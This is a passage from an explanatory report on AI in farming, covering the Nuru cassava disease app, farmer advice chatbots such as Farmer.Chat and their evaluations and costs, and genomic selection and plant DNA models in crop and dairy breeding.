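Nuru uses an *object detector*, a network that draws a box around each thing it finds in a picture and names it. When the user points the phone at a leaf, the app marks the parts that show symptoms. The first published version combined a detector called SSD with MobileNet, a convolutional network that Google designed for phones. MobileNet needs less computation because it splits each filter into two steps, one that finds patterns within each layer of the image and one that combines the layers. A standard SSD network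 built on MobileNet has about 7 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. PlantVillage trained its detector on a few thousand photographs of cassava leaves. It does not appear to have published a parameter count for the current version.

In 2020 researchers from the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, Penn State and other institutions, some of whom had built the app, published a comparison of Nuru with farmers and extension agents (government advisers who visit farms) in East Africa. Nuru identified the symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40–58% for extension agents and 18–31% for farmers. Its accuracy in the field rose to 74–88% when it checked six leaves on each plant.

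Checking more leaves helps because an infected plant may not show clear symptoms on all of them. Suppose the app detects the disease on 40% of the leaves of infected plants. Six independent checks would then detect it on 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95% of those plants. In practice the gain is smaller, since leaves on the same plant tend to look alike. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the app wrongly flags 3% of healthy leaves, six checks would flag about 17% of healthy plants.

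The evidence since then is thin. Extension workers who used Nuru for two weeks became only slightly better at recognising the diseases themselves. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether farmers who use the app harvest more cassava. A diagnosis alone may do little, because no spray cures a plant of either virus. A farmer can pull up infected plants, and can replant with healthy cuttings of a tolerant variety if anyone nearby has them. Funding is another obstacle, because the US Agency for International Development, which had helped fund PlantVillage, closed in 2025.

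### From test photographs to fields

Researchers often report accuracies well above 65% for identifying plant diseases. In 2016 a group that included PlantVillage's founder trained neural networks on 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops. The best one was about 99% accurate on photographs left out of its training, but only 31% accurate on pictures from other sources.

The photographs were the main problem. Most showed a single picked leaf on a plain background, and each disease was often photographed in one session, in the same light and on the same table, so a network can learn to recognise the table instead of the disease. Another researcher showed this in 2022 by training a program on just eight background pixels from each picture. It named the right crop and disease 49% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

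Real fields add difficulties such as hard shadows, overlapping leaves, dust, and plants with two diseases or the first faint signs of one. When PlantVillage's researchers tested their cassava detector on 720 diseased leaflets in Tanzania, its score for obvious symptoms was 32% lower than on test photographs, mostly because it missed more of the diseased leaflets. The score combines the share of diseased leaflets that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

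Training a model on photographs from many farms, seasons and phones helps more than training a larger one on a narrow set. John Deere can collect these photographs from its own machines, while a public project with little money has to send people out to take them. Better hardware also helps. Deere is adding cameras at the front of its sprayers, partly to reduce interference from dust.

### General-purpose models on crops

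General-purpose models are trained on a far wider range of photographs, so they might cope better with unfamiliar fields. In late 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested several of them, without extra training, on 27 collections of photographs of plant diseases, pests and weeds. They were consistently less accurate than YOLO11, a small network trained separately for these tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model at the time, did best of the general-purpose models, choosing the right answer from a list about 62% of the time. Without a list, the general-purpose models were usually right less than 25% of the time, though accepting answers with the same meaning raised the best score to about 30%.

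That comparison favours the small network because it was trained on pictures from the same collections as the test photographs. The 2016 network reached 99% under the same conditions. The general-purpose models did not have this advantage, and some of their errors may matter little to a farmer. A fairer test would try both on farms that neither was trained on.

Another 2025 test, AgroBench, covered 682 types of crop disease, far more than any app like Nuru. Most of the open-weight models tested did little better than chance at identifying weeds. But researchers at Iowa State University found that giving general-purpose models eight labelled photographs raised the best one's average score on identification tasks from 46 to 73 out of 100. This could help growers of minor crops that no company will build an app for, and better models have come out since. A phone app that relied on one of the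 larger models would need an internet connection, which Nuru's makers chose not to require.

None of this is much use to a sprayer with 0.15 seconds to act, but larger models can help build the small network inside it. The network learns from pictures in which people have marked every weed and crop plant, pixel by pixel. Segment Anything, an image model that Meta released in 2023, can outline almost any object after a click, so a person only has to correct the outline and name the plant. If tracing every plant by hand took 20 minutes a picture and correcting the model's outlines took 5, marking 10,000 pictures would take about 830 hours instead of 3,300.

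Naming the plants is harder to automate. If a model is wrong about a third of the time, even with a list to choose from, a smaller network trained on its output would learn its mistakes unless a weed scientist checked the labels. A stronger general-purpose model could reduce that checking, so a pause might slow the development of apps for new crops and diseases. Segment Anything would remain available, since anyone can already download it, and someone would still have to photograph the fields.

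## Advice chatbots for farmers

Sprayer cameras and crop disease apps each do one job. A farmer may also want to know when to plant beans, what to feed a sick cow, or why a government payment has not arrived. Extension agents are supposed to answer such questions, but Kenya has about one for every 1,000 farmers, or by some estimates one for every 4,000. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model can respond to questions on all these subjects, so farm advice depends on such models more directly than any other use of AI in farming covered so far.

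The best-documented example is Farmer.Chat, from Digital Green, a non-profit that had spent years making training videos with farmers. Digital Green launched it in Kenya on the messaging app Telegram in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### From a spoken question to an answer

Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five advice chatbots for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including Farmer.Chat. In their example, the rains are late and a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, asks in Swahili when she should plant.

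A speech recognition model turns the farmer's recorded question into written Swahili, and a translation model turns that into English. The software then works out that the question is about beans and needs a weather forecast, which it fetches from an outside service. Next it searches a library of documents that agricultural experts have checked. It converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage about sowing after the first heavy rain can match a question about planting time even if the two share no words. A language model writes an answer from the forecast and the chosen passages, the translation model puts it into Swahili, and a speech program reads it aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

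*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) lists the models in the chatbot's first version. GPT-4, a frontier model when the service opened, sorted passages by relevance, and the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 did the other language work. Google Translate and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, could handle translation and speech. An answer took nine seconds on average, and sorting passages took about a third of that time.

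Each step can introduce an error that the next one builds on. Collis and colleagues report that speech recognition can transcribe a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, so the software searches for advice on mosquitoes. Translation programs have also translated one spelling of the Hindi word for paddy as "money".

Suppose speech recognition captures the meaning of 90% of questions, translation preserves it in 95%, the search finds the right document for 85%, and the language model writes a sound answer 95% of the time. If these errors are independent, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 69% of questions get a sound answer. A perfect language model would raise this to 73%, while a search that succeeded 95% of the time would raise it to 77%. These figures are invented, but Farmer.Chat's early record also suggests that failing to find the right document is a bigger problem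 than the language model. It answered about three quarters of questions, and two thirds of its failures came from gaps in the library, so missing documents left about one question in six unanswered.

### What has changed since the first version

By February 2026 Digital Green was running the service on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which it had trained further on farming questions. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), the change cut costs and kept the answers good.

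By early July 2026 Digital Green had released a rebuilt version of its chatbot, FarmerChat, described in *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026). Farmers can type, talk or send a photograph, and the chatbot may ask a question or two before it answers. In 2024 it had about 15,000 users in four countries. Digital Green now says FarmerChat reaches more than 1.7 million farmers in six countries and 16 languages. The organization has not said which model V2 uses.

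Farmer.Chat's makers needed GPT-4, then a frontier model, in 2023, but within three years the chatbot was running on a much smaller model.

### India's government services

India's agriculture ministry launched the chatbot Kisan e-Mitra in September 2023 to answer questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays landholding farmers 6,000 rupees (roughly $70) a year. Farmers can speak to it in 11 languages. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that the chatbot has resolved more than 8.2 million queries. Answering many of them probably required a farmer's payment record more than knowledge of farming.

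A newer platform, Bharat-VISTAAR, covers farming itself. The government announced it in the February 2026 budget as a multilingual tool that would combine official farm records with guidance from state research institutes. Farmers can phone its voice assistant, Bharati, according to Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). In November, Telangana's agriculture minister said farmers there would get the advice in Telugu, the state's main language, according to the newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026).

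The government does not appear to have said which language models run either service, or to have published tests of their answers. The government might not need a foreign model. BharatGen, a publicly funded project to build Indian language models, has made a prototype called Krishi Sathi. It runs on a model further trained on Indian farming data, works out what the farmer wants, and then searches a farming database (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025, *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering*). But it handles only Hindi and English.

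The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) uses the term "small AI" for advice tools that work on basic smartphones. The model behind such a tool may still be large, since the phone may only be sending a recording to a data centre.

### Counts, surveys and expert ratings

Registrations are weak evidence that a service helps anyone. India's Kisan Sarathi, which connects farmers to human experts, had 29.5 million registered farmers by June 2026 but had handled only 1.92 million queries in five years, or about one for every 15 farmers, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). About 98% of registered farmers had signed up while visiting a local farm science centre.

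Digital Green reports that in India, the share of people opening its app who asked a question rose from 37% to 59% with V2. In Kenya, most of even the most active users had stopped by week ten, but the share still using the app at that point rose from 8.7% with the previous version to 14.8% with V2. Digital Green compared different periods, so the season may explain some of the change.

The claim that about 70% of farmers act on the advice comes from a 2025 survey of 450 Kenyan users, conducted for Digital Green by the research company 60 Decibels. The 70% are those who said they had applied a recommendation within 30 days. The survey covered only people who used the app, nobody checked their fields, and some would have done the same thing without it. A wider survey of over 800 users of the five chatbots found that users were unusually willing to recommend them. But 30% had a degree or other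 higher qualification, far more than among small farmers generally, and a third said the information was not always easy to understand.

Four agronomists compared replies from ordinary GPT-4o mini with replies from a version that Digital Green had trained further. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the trained version in 203 of 308 cases. They had to choose one even if they saw no difference, which may have exaggerated the gap. In a separate test, Collis and colleagues put 114 questions from Kenya and India to several language models. Agronomists rated the answers highly, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest difference.

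Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that measures whether a language-model chatbot changes farmers' practices, yields or income.

### Phone advice without a chatbot

Older phone services give an idea of what to expect from chatbots. In *Realizing the potential of digital development*, Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) combined studies of farm advice sent by mobile phone, mostly as text and voice messages, in sub-Saharan Africa and India. The advice raised yields by 4% and the odds that farmers used recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22%. The researchers estimated that the benefits were probably about ten times the costs, because messages are cheap. Kremer's non-profit, Precision Development, provides such services.

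A 4% gain on a two-tonne maize harvest is 80 kilograms, worth $16 at $200 a tonne. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites an average cost of $1.75 per farmer a year across 15 digital advice services, so that gain would be worth about nine times the cost. But the article also mentions services that had limited effects, including text messages in India.

A larger set of experiments makes it less certain that a chatbot would do better than plain text messages. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six text-message trials covering 128,000 farmers in East Africa. The messages raised the odds of adopting recommended practices by 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 29%). Repeating the messages increased the effect, but giving more detailed local information did not, and personal detail is much of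 what a chatbot offers. But a farmer who asks about a pest in her own field may pay more attention to the answer than to a detailed text she never asked for.

Advice may help farmers most in bad years. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a phone advice service with 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, India. Yields rose modestly on average, but in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, the service raised harvests by up to 9% and cut severe crop losses by up to 21%.

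*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025) describes a registered trial of the chatbot Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Half the villages get the chatbot, and the researchers will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income over two seasons. The trial runs until March 2027.

A second trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, will finish in January 2028. It can probably detect a change in farming practices as large as the one that text messages produced. If 45% of farmers already use chemical fertiliser, raising the odds by 22% would bring that to 50%, and the trial can detect a rise of 3.5 percentage points. But according to the calculations in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), it has a good chance of detecting a gain in farm revenue only if the gain is about 21% or more. It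 would probably miss a 4% gain, which would be in line with the older services' effect on yields.

A Nigerian trial in 240 villages compares different ways of presenting advice and risk. Every group gets a chatbot, so the trial cannot measure the effect of having one.

### Small models against large ones

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), by Digital Green's own researchers, is the most detailed published comparison of models on farming questions. The researchers collected 11,966 questions, mostly from farmers in Bihar, with expert-checked answers. They split the answers into short facts, such as how much urea to put on rice and how many days after transplanting to apply it. They then trained models to list the right facts for each question, and had a second small model rewrite the list in friendly language with safety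 advice.

They scored each answer on *recall*, the share of the expert's facts it included, and *precision*, the share of its own facts that matched the expert's. The combined score is

2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

| Model | Recall | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6% | 62.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
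| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 32.2% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, further trained | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, further trained on more data | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Gemma 2, an open-weight model that can run on one graphics card, did as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Training on farming data made far more difference than model size. GPT-4o mini with this training did better than every model without it, although Gemini 1.5 Pro came close. Data quality also mattered. After training on 62,000 examples from mixed sources, many of them written by AI, GPT-4o mini did worse than with no extra training.

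The test favours the trained models because its questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the models could learn which details these particular experts liked to include. The trained models also gave about 40% more facts per answer, which tends to raise recall. A fact that does not match the expert's list may still be correct. The researchers tested no frontier model from 2026. Two large open-weight models from 2025, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2, scored below 24%, but their answers were also rated only 50–56% relevant, compared with 90% or more for most others. The researchers say the wording of the instructions may be partly to blame, so these scores are poor evidence against large models in general.

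### What a question costs

Singh, Ganesh and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o mini at 15% of GPT-4's, but the saving appears much bigger at OpenAI's list prices. For a question of 200 tokens (pieces of words) and an answer of 500, GPT-4 cost 3.6 cents at its original price, while a further-trained GPT-4o mini cost about 0.07 cents. Ten million such questions a year would cost $360,000 with GPT-4 and about $6,600 with the further-trained GPT-4o mini.

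At that price, the language model may be the cheapest part of the service. Google Translate's list price is $20 per million characters, so translating a 2,000-character answer costs 4 cents, about 60 times as much as generating it. A service can reduce the translation cost by negotiating a discount or using Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology, as Farmer.Chat has done. It can also use a language model that answers well in the farmer's language, so a stronger model might save money even at a higher price.

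### The case for stronger models

Language is probably the best argument for further progress at the frontier. In 2024, Farmer.Chat's makers got worse answers when the model wrote directly in the farmer's language than when it wrote in English and another program translated. Collis and colleagues report that by early 2026 the best models could reason and translate in one step for some languages, including Swahili and Hindi, which removes a source of errors and speeds up replies. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also improved substantially on some languages with little written text, while open-weight models lagged well behind. On IrokoBench, a 2025 test in African languages, the best open-weight model reached only 63% of GPT-4o's score. Farmers who speak these languages might have to wait longer for a cheap model to catch up, and a pause in frontier development might add to the delay.

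But more capable models have not yet removed the need to collect speech recordings. To build speech recognition for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language with millions of speakers, Digital Green and its partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and checked 76 hours of it. Their system was the best Gikuyu speech recognition then available. However, translation programs lost much of the meaning of its transcripts, perhaps because Gikuyu has no standard spelling and the programs were sensitive to which accent marks appeared.

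Open-ended questions are another reason to want a stronger model. Farmers often send fragments such as "coffee spraying", and the right advice can depend on what grew in the field last year, how much fertiliser is already in the soil and what the farmer can afford. Collis and colleagues found it hard even to write non-trivial questions with a single correct answer. A score based on matching an expert's list may therefore not capture much of what a better model would add, such as asking a clarifying question first.

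The most direct evidence comes from a farm management contest in Nebraska. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, researchers gave GPT-4o data on soil, weather and past harvests and let it make the decisions for one plot through a whole season. The plot finished in the top third, but a single plot would do that by chance one time in three. Also, few small farmers have such detailed soil records.

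### Documents, trust and money

Farmer.Chat's users trusted it more when they knew the information came from the agriculture ministry or another source they recognised. Many first tried the advice on a small part of their land. In Ghana, extension officers checked draft answers from a tool called Pezego, and the farmers surveyed strongly agreed that this increased their trust. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) presents this as proof that automated advice lacks credibility, but a survey of only 36 farmers can do no more than suggest it. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports similar findings from India and Kenya, where trust grew when the chatbot's advice fitted farmers' experience and what advisers had already told them.

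Precision Development decided against a chatbot. Its PaddyAI instead helps agronomists write advice for individual farmers, using crop calendars and guidance that the agronomists supply. A stronger model might write better drafts, but the agronomists would still have to supply the local knowledge, which Collis and colleagues found slow and laborious to collect. Most good material was in English, some of it was private, and qualified staff had to check even the public documents. A shared library of this material would help every service, whichever model it used.

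Poor mobile connections also limit these services, particularly when farmers send photographs or recordings. Of the surveyed users who had not applied the advice they received, half blamed a lack of money or said they could not get seed, fertiliser or other inputs. Digital Green plans to add an OpenAI agent that would compare local prices for fertiliser and help farmers buy it. The agent could help when the nearest shop is expensive or out of stock, and it might need a more capable model than giving advice does. But a farmer who cannot afford fertiliser at any local price would still need credit or a subsidy.

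## Crop breeding

A better crop variety can help even a farmer who never asks for advice, because the improvement is in the seed. The first Green Revolution relied on short wheat and rice plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, and the second one, which Amodei hopes for, would also depend largely on breeding.

Breeders start by crossing two good parents. They select among the offspring for several generations, test the most promising lines in many places, and enter the best in official trials before release. Yield depends on thousands of genes, most of which have tiny effects, so breeders can't tell how much grain a seedling will produce by looking at it. Since the 2000s, they have increasingly predicted yield from DNA, a method called *genomic selection*.

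### How genomic selection works

The breeder first grows a few hundred or a few thousand plants, measures their yields and reads their DNA at thousands of *markers*, places where plants of the same species often differ by one letter. Each plant gets a 0, 1 or 2 at each marker, for the number of copies it has of one version. The breeder then fits a linear equation:

predicted yield = *μ* + *x*₁*β*₁ + *x*₂*β*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*β*ₙ

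Here *μ* is a baseline, each *x* is a count of copies, and each *β* is the estimated effect of one copy. There are usually far more markers than plants, so many different sets of effects would fit the measurements perfectly, mostly by luck. The standard method, gBLUP, is equivalent to choosing the effects that minimise

Σ(measured yield − predicted yield)² + *λ*(*β*₁² + *β*₂² + … + *β*ₙ²).

The second part penalises large effects, and *λ* sets how heavily. Finally, the breeder reads the DNA of seedlings that have never been in a field trial and crosses those with the highest predictions.

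Suppose a wheat has a baseline yield of 6.0 tonnes a hectare, and three markers have effects of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 tonnes a copy. Seedling A has 2, 1 and 0 copies, so its predicted yield is 6.0 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 6.30 tonnes. Seedling B has 0, 0 and 2 copies, so its predicted yield is 6.10 tonnes. Some of their descendants will have 2, 0 and 2 copies and a predicted yield of 6.50 tonnes, and a DNA test can identify them as soon as they sprout.

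### The record in dairy cattle

The best-documented success is in dairy cattle. Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to have to wait until a bull's daughters were being milked to judge it. By then the bull was four or five years old. The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. According to *The Effect of Genomics*, from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the evaluations, breeders can now use a bull at the age of one.

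*Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) measures progress by *net merit*, an estimate of the lifetime profit that an animal's genes bring. Among Holstein bulls on the market, net merit rose by an average of $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009, and $85 a year from 2011. The rate had already tripled before genomic selection arrived, so other improvements may explain part of the later rise. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found smaller increases, of 33% to 71%, in three breeds in France.

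Breeders use a standard formula for the speed of improvement:

gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic variation ÷ generation interval

Selection intensity is how choosy the breeder is, and the generation interval is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. Genomic selection makes the judgement of each bull less accurate but has halved the generation interval. Choices' *After a decade of genomic testing are milk yields being impacted* puts the reliability of a young bull's DNA test at 65–75%, compared with 90–95% once its daughters have milk records. Accuracy is the square root of reliability, so it falls from about 0.96 to 0.84. Combined with the shorter interval, this makes gains about 75% faster at the same selection intensity (0.84 ÷ 0.96 × 2 = 1.75).

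The model behind this has 78,964 marker effects for each trait, about a thousandth as many parameters as AlphaFold 2. The data were much harder to get than the model. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025), the animal geneticist Cole credits milk records that go back to the late nineteenth century in some countries. Breeders must also keep measuring, because every generation reshuffles the DNA and weakens the link between a marker and the gene it stands for, so old estimates gradually become less accurate.

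### The record in crops

Crops have less to gain from genomic selection than cattle, because a breeder can measure a plant's own yield within a season. The effect on crops is also harder to establish, according to *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*, which covers the German seed company KWS and the international maize and wheat centre CIMMYT as well as dairy cattle.

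The closest evidence comes from experiments in which breeders chose some plants by DNA and others by field trial, then grew both. In *Development and Proof-of-Concept Application of Genome-Enabled Selection for Pea Grain Yield*, peas chosen by DNA yielded 0.394 tonnes a hectare more than their parents under severe drought, and peas chosen by field trial yielded 0.399 tonnes more. Beyene, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Comparison of Tropical Maize Hybrids Selected Through Genomic and Phenotypic Selections*, also found similar gains from the two methods in Kenya, and choosing by DNA cost about a third less.

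In a single round of selection, genomic prediction roughly matches a field trial, but it can be cheaper and quicker. *Genomic prediction for the Germplasm Enhancement of Maize project* estimates that prediction could replace one year of field testing in an American programme and shorten each breeding cycle by 1 to 1.5 years. It also estimates that one round of prediction would produce 0.95 to 2.58 times the gain of field selection, depending on the trait and the group of plants, but nobody had yet grown the plants to check.

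### Linear models against deep learning

Breeders would have a reason to want more powerful AI if it made better predictions from the same markers, but so far it mostly hasn't. Kusmec, Negus and Yu (2025), in *Critical evaluation of the theory and practice of feed-forward neural networks*, compared 18 neural networks with simpler models on 41,513 records of maize yields, and tested them on 16 combinations of site and year left out of the training data. The simpler models included gBLUP and other kernel models, which predict a plant's yield from those of similar plants and can allow for genes that affect one another.

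Two of the three types of neural network were slightly better than gBLUP at choosing parents, but only with one of three ways of preparing the DNA data. When predicting yields from DNA, soil and weather together, the networks were significantly worse than the best kernel models in every comparison. The best kernel model's typical error was 0.767 standard deviations of yield, about 12% smaller than the 0.872 an earlier team had reached on the same collection of trials by combining several models, including neural networks. Kusmec and colleagues ran most of their models on a laptop.

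One reason is that a parent passes on single versions of its genes, not the whole combination that made it successful, so a breeder choosing parents mostly needs the sum of the genes' separate effects. The data are also small by the standards of deep learning, and public breeding programmes are unlikely to collect plant records on that scale. Kusmec and colleagues tested only one family of networks and think others might do better. *Artificial intelligence in animal breeding and genetics* reports mixed results in livestock, with networks ahead on some traits in pigs.

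### Language models for plant DNA

Predictions often stop improving as more markers are added. Alagarasan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Genomic language model-based genomic prediction in plant breeding* that DNA language models could help. These narrow models learn from raw DNA, without measurements of plants, by predicting hidden letters in the sequence. If a model assigns one letter a high probability at a position, evolution has probably preserved that letter, and a mutation there is probably harmful. Breeders could use these predictions to avoid harmful mutations that are too rare for genomic selection to detect.

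PlantCaduceus, a model from a group led by Cornell University, has a few hundred million parameters and was trained on the genomes of 16 flowering plants. After further training on thale cress, a weed that biologists use as a model plant, it could find where genes start in maize, although the two species diverged 160 million years ago. *Cross-species modeling of plant genomes at single-nucleotide resolution* (2025) also reports that the mutations it marked as harmful were on average three times rarer than those flagged by the usual method, as one would expect if natural selection were removing them. In *A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes* (2024), Mendoza-Revilla, Trop and colleagues describe AgroNT, which has a billion parameters and was trained on the genomes of 48 species. They used it to estimate the effects of more than 10 million possible mutations in cassava.

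The Cornell group's next model shows how much specialisation can matter. In *PlantCAD2*, Zhai, Gokaslan and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on 65 plant genomes, from 88 million to nearly 700 million parameters. The largest beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 10 of 12 tests, although Evo 2 was trained on over 310 times as much DNA, from all kinds of life. Size still mattered within the PlantCAD2 family. When the researchers cut the model to 20 million parameters, its AUC for identifying DNA that related grasses have preserved fell from 0.725 to 0.593, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

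PlantCAD2 is much worse at the task closest to a breeder's. Breeders choose between versions of the same gene, but when researchers used the model to predict how strongly different maize lines would express the same gene, the typical correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.14, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary network trained from scratch. All of these are computer tests, and nobody appears to have published a field trial of a crop that breeders chose with a plant DNA model. AgTechNavigator's *Living Models emerges from stealth with $7m to build AI ‘foundation models’* (2026) does report one start-up's claim that its model, BOTANIC, could cut years from seed development.

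The largest PlantCAD2 model took 28 days to train on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $86,000 to $172,000 to rent at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. At full speed, the chips would have done about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, half as many as GPT-3 needed, but the model's true total is probably well below 1.5 × 10²³. A pause aimed at frontier models would not affect a model like this, but a rule that used the revoked American order's 10²³ threshold for biology might cover its successor. Zhai and colleagues declare only one use of a general-purpose model, which was asking Claude to check their paper's grammar.

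### Varieties that AI helped to design

Large seed companies have used genomic selection for years, so it probably contributed to some varieties now on sale. Whether those count as AI varieties depends on whether the linear equation used in genomic selection counts as AI.

The clearest example of a crop designed with newer AI is a dry bean from Canada, described in the University of Guelph's *Meet the First Beans Designed with Help From AI* (2026). The university's BeanGPT draws on more than 314,000 scientific articles, 40 years of breeders' notes, and data on genes, weather and soil. It narrowed tens of thousands of possible crosses to a few hundred and explained its suggestions. Breeders then made the cross by hand and grew five generations. Mohsen Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi, who leads the programme, says the new part is that AI helped them choose which cross to make.

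The bean is in the field and could reach farmers within a few years. Yoosefzadeh Najafabadi says it has higher yield and better disease resistance, but the university gave no figures and no comparison with crosses that breeders chose unaided. It also did not name the model behind BeanGPT. Reading old notes and articles suits a language model, so this work may really depend on general-purpose models, though an existing one was evidently good enough.

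Other projects are at an earlier stage. Heritable Agriculture, a Google spinoff, has helped to choose strawberry crosses, according to AgWeb's *Turning AI Plant Science Into a Commercial Tool*. AI also designed OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing tool. In rice cells, it made the intended cuts 10% to 17% of the time, about as often as the ordinary version, according to Plantae's *Letter. OpenCRISPR-1 in rice*.

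### What intelligence can shorten

Drug developers spend most of their time on trials, and plant breeders have a similar problem with seasons. The years in this table are invented, but a new wheat could plausibly take about this long:

| Step | Today | With excellent prediction | With faster generations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and crossing parents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growing generations until lines breed true | 3 | 3 | 1 |
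| Breeder's own field trials | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Official trials | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplying seed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total years | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Prediction mainly reduces the number of field trials breeders need. They still need some, because a variety that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one, and breeders cannot control the weather. Data from past trials can replace some of this testing. The German plant research institute IPK Gatersleben (2026) describes a project that pools data from many years of late-stage wheat trials to predict which varieties will suit which conditions.

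Better growing methods let breeders grow more generations a year. After a cross, each round of self-pollination halves the share of genes that still vary within a line, so five rounds leave about 3%. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheats of the first Green Revolution, grew two generations a year by moving seed between parts of Mexico with different seasons. In 2018 researchers reported growing up to six generations a year under lamps lit for 22 hours a day.

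Approval depends on the law. The UK Parliament passed an act in 2023 to ease the rules for gene-edited crops in England, and detailed regulations followed in 2025, according to ISAAA's *Rothamsted Research Drills First Precision-Bred Crop in Historic Field Trial*. Seed World's *Gene-Edited Barley First to Receive UK Precision-Bred Crop Marketing Notice* (2026) reports that the first crop to receive a marketing notice was a barley for animal feed.

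How quickly breeders can supply seed of a new variety depends on how many seeds each plant produces. If farmers sow 150 kilograms of wheat per hectare and harvest 6 tonnes, each tonne of seed becomes 40. A breeder with one tonne of a new variety has 1,600 tonnes after two seasons, enough for about 11,000 hectares, and needs a third season to supply 400,000 hectares. India avoided this delay in 1966 by importing 18,000 tonnes of Borlaug's wheat seed from Mexico. Farmers must also want the variety and be able to buy it. Dynasty, a kidney bean that Guelph bred before BeanGPT, now covers more than 90% of Ontario's kidney bean land.

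In the long run, the time between one set of parents and the next matters more than the time to market, because breeders can cross the best seedlings again long before any variety is on sale. If each cycle raises yield by 4%, yields are 17% higher after 20 years with five-year cycles and 37% higher with cycles half as long. Genomic selection makes the shorter cycle possible, but simulations reviewed in *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation* show that it also uses up genetic diversity faster, so each cycle may eventually bring smaller gains.

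Stronger general-purpose models could help most with gene editing, which can put a useful change into a good variety without years of crossing. Choosing which gene to change, like choosing a drug target, means weighing thousands of papers and experiments. But breeders already have more promising discoveries than they can use. Seed World's *Great Wheat Traits Are Being Found. Why Aren’t More Reaching Breeders?* (2026) describes a three-year British project, led by the crop research organisation Niab, whose sole purpose is to move known traits into modern European wheat so that breeders can try them.
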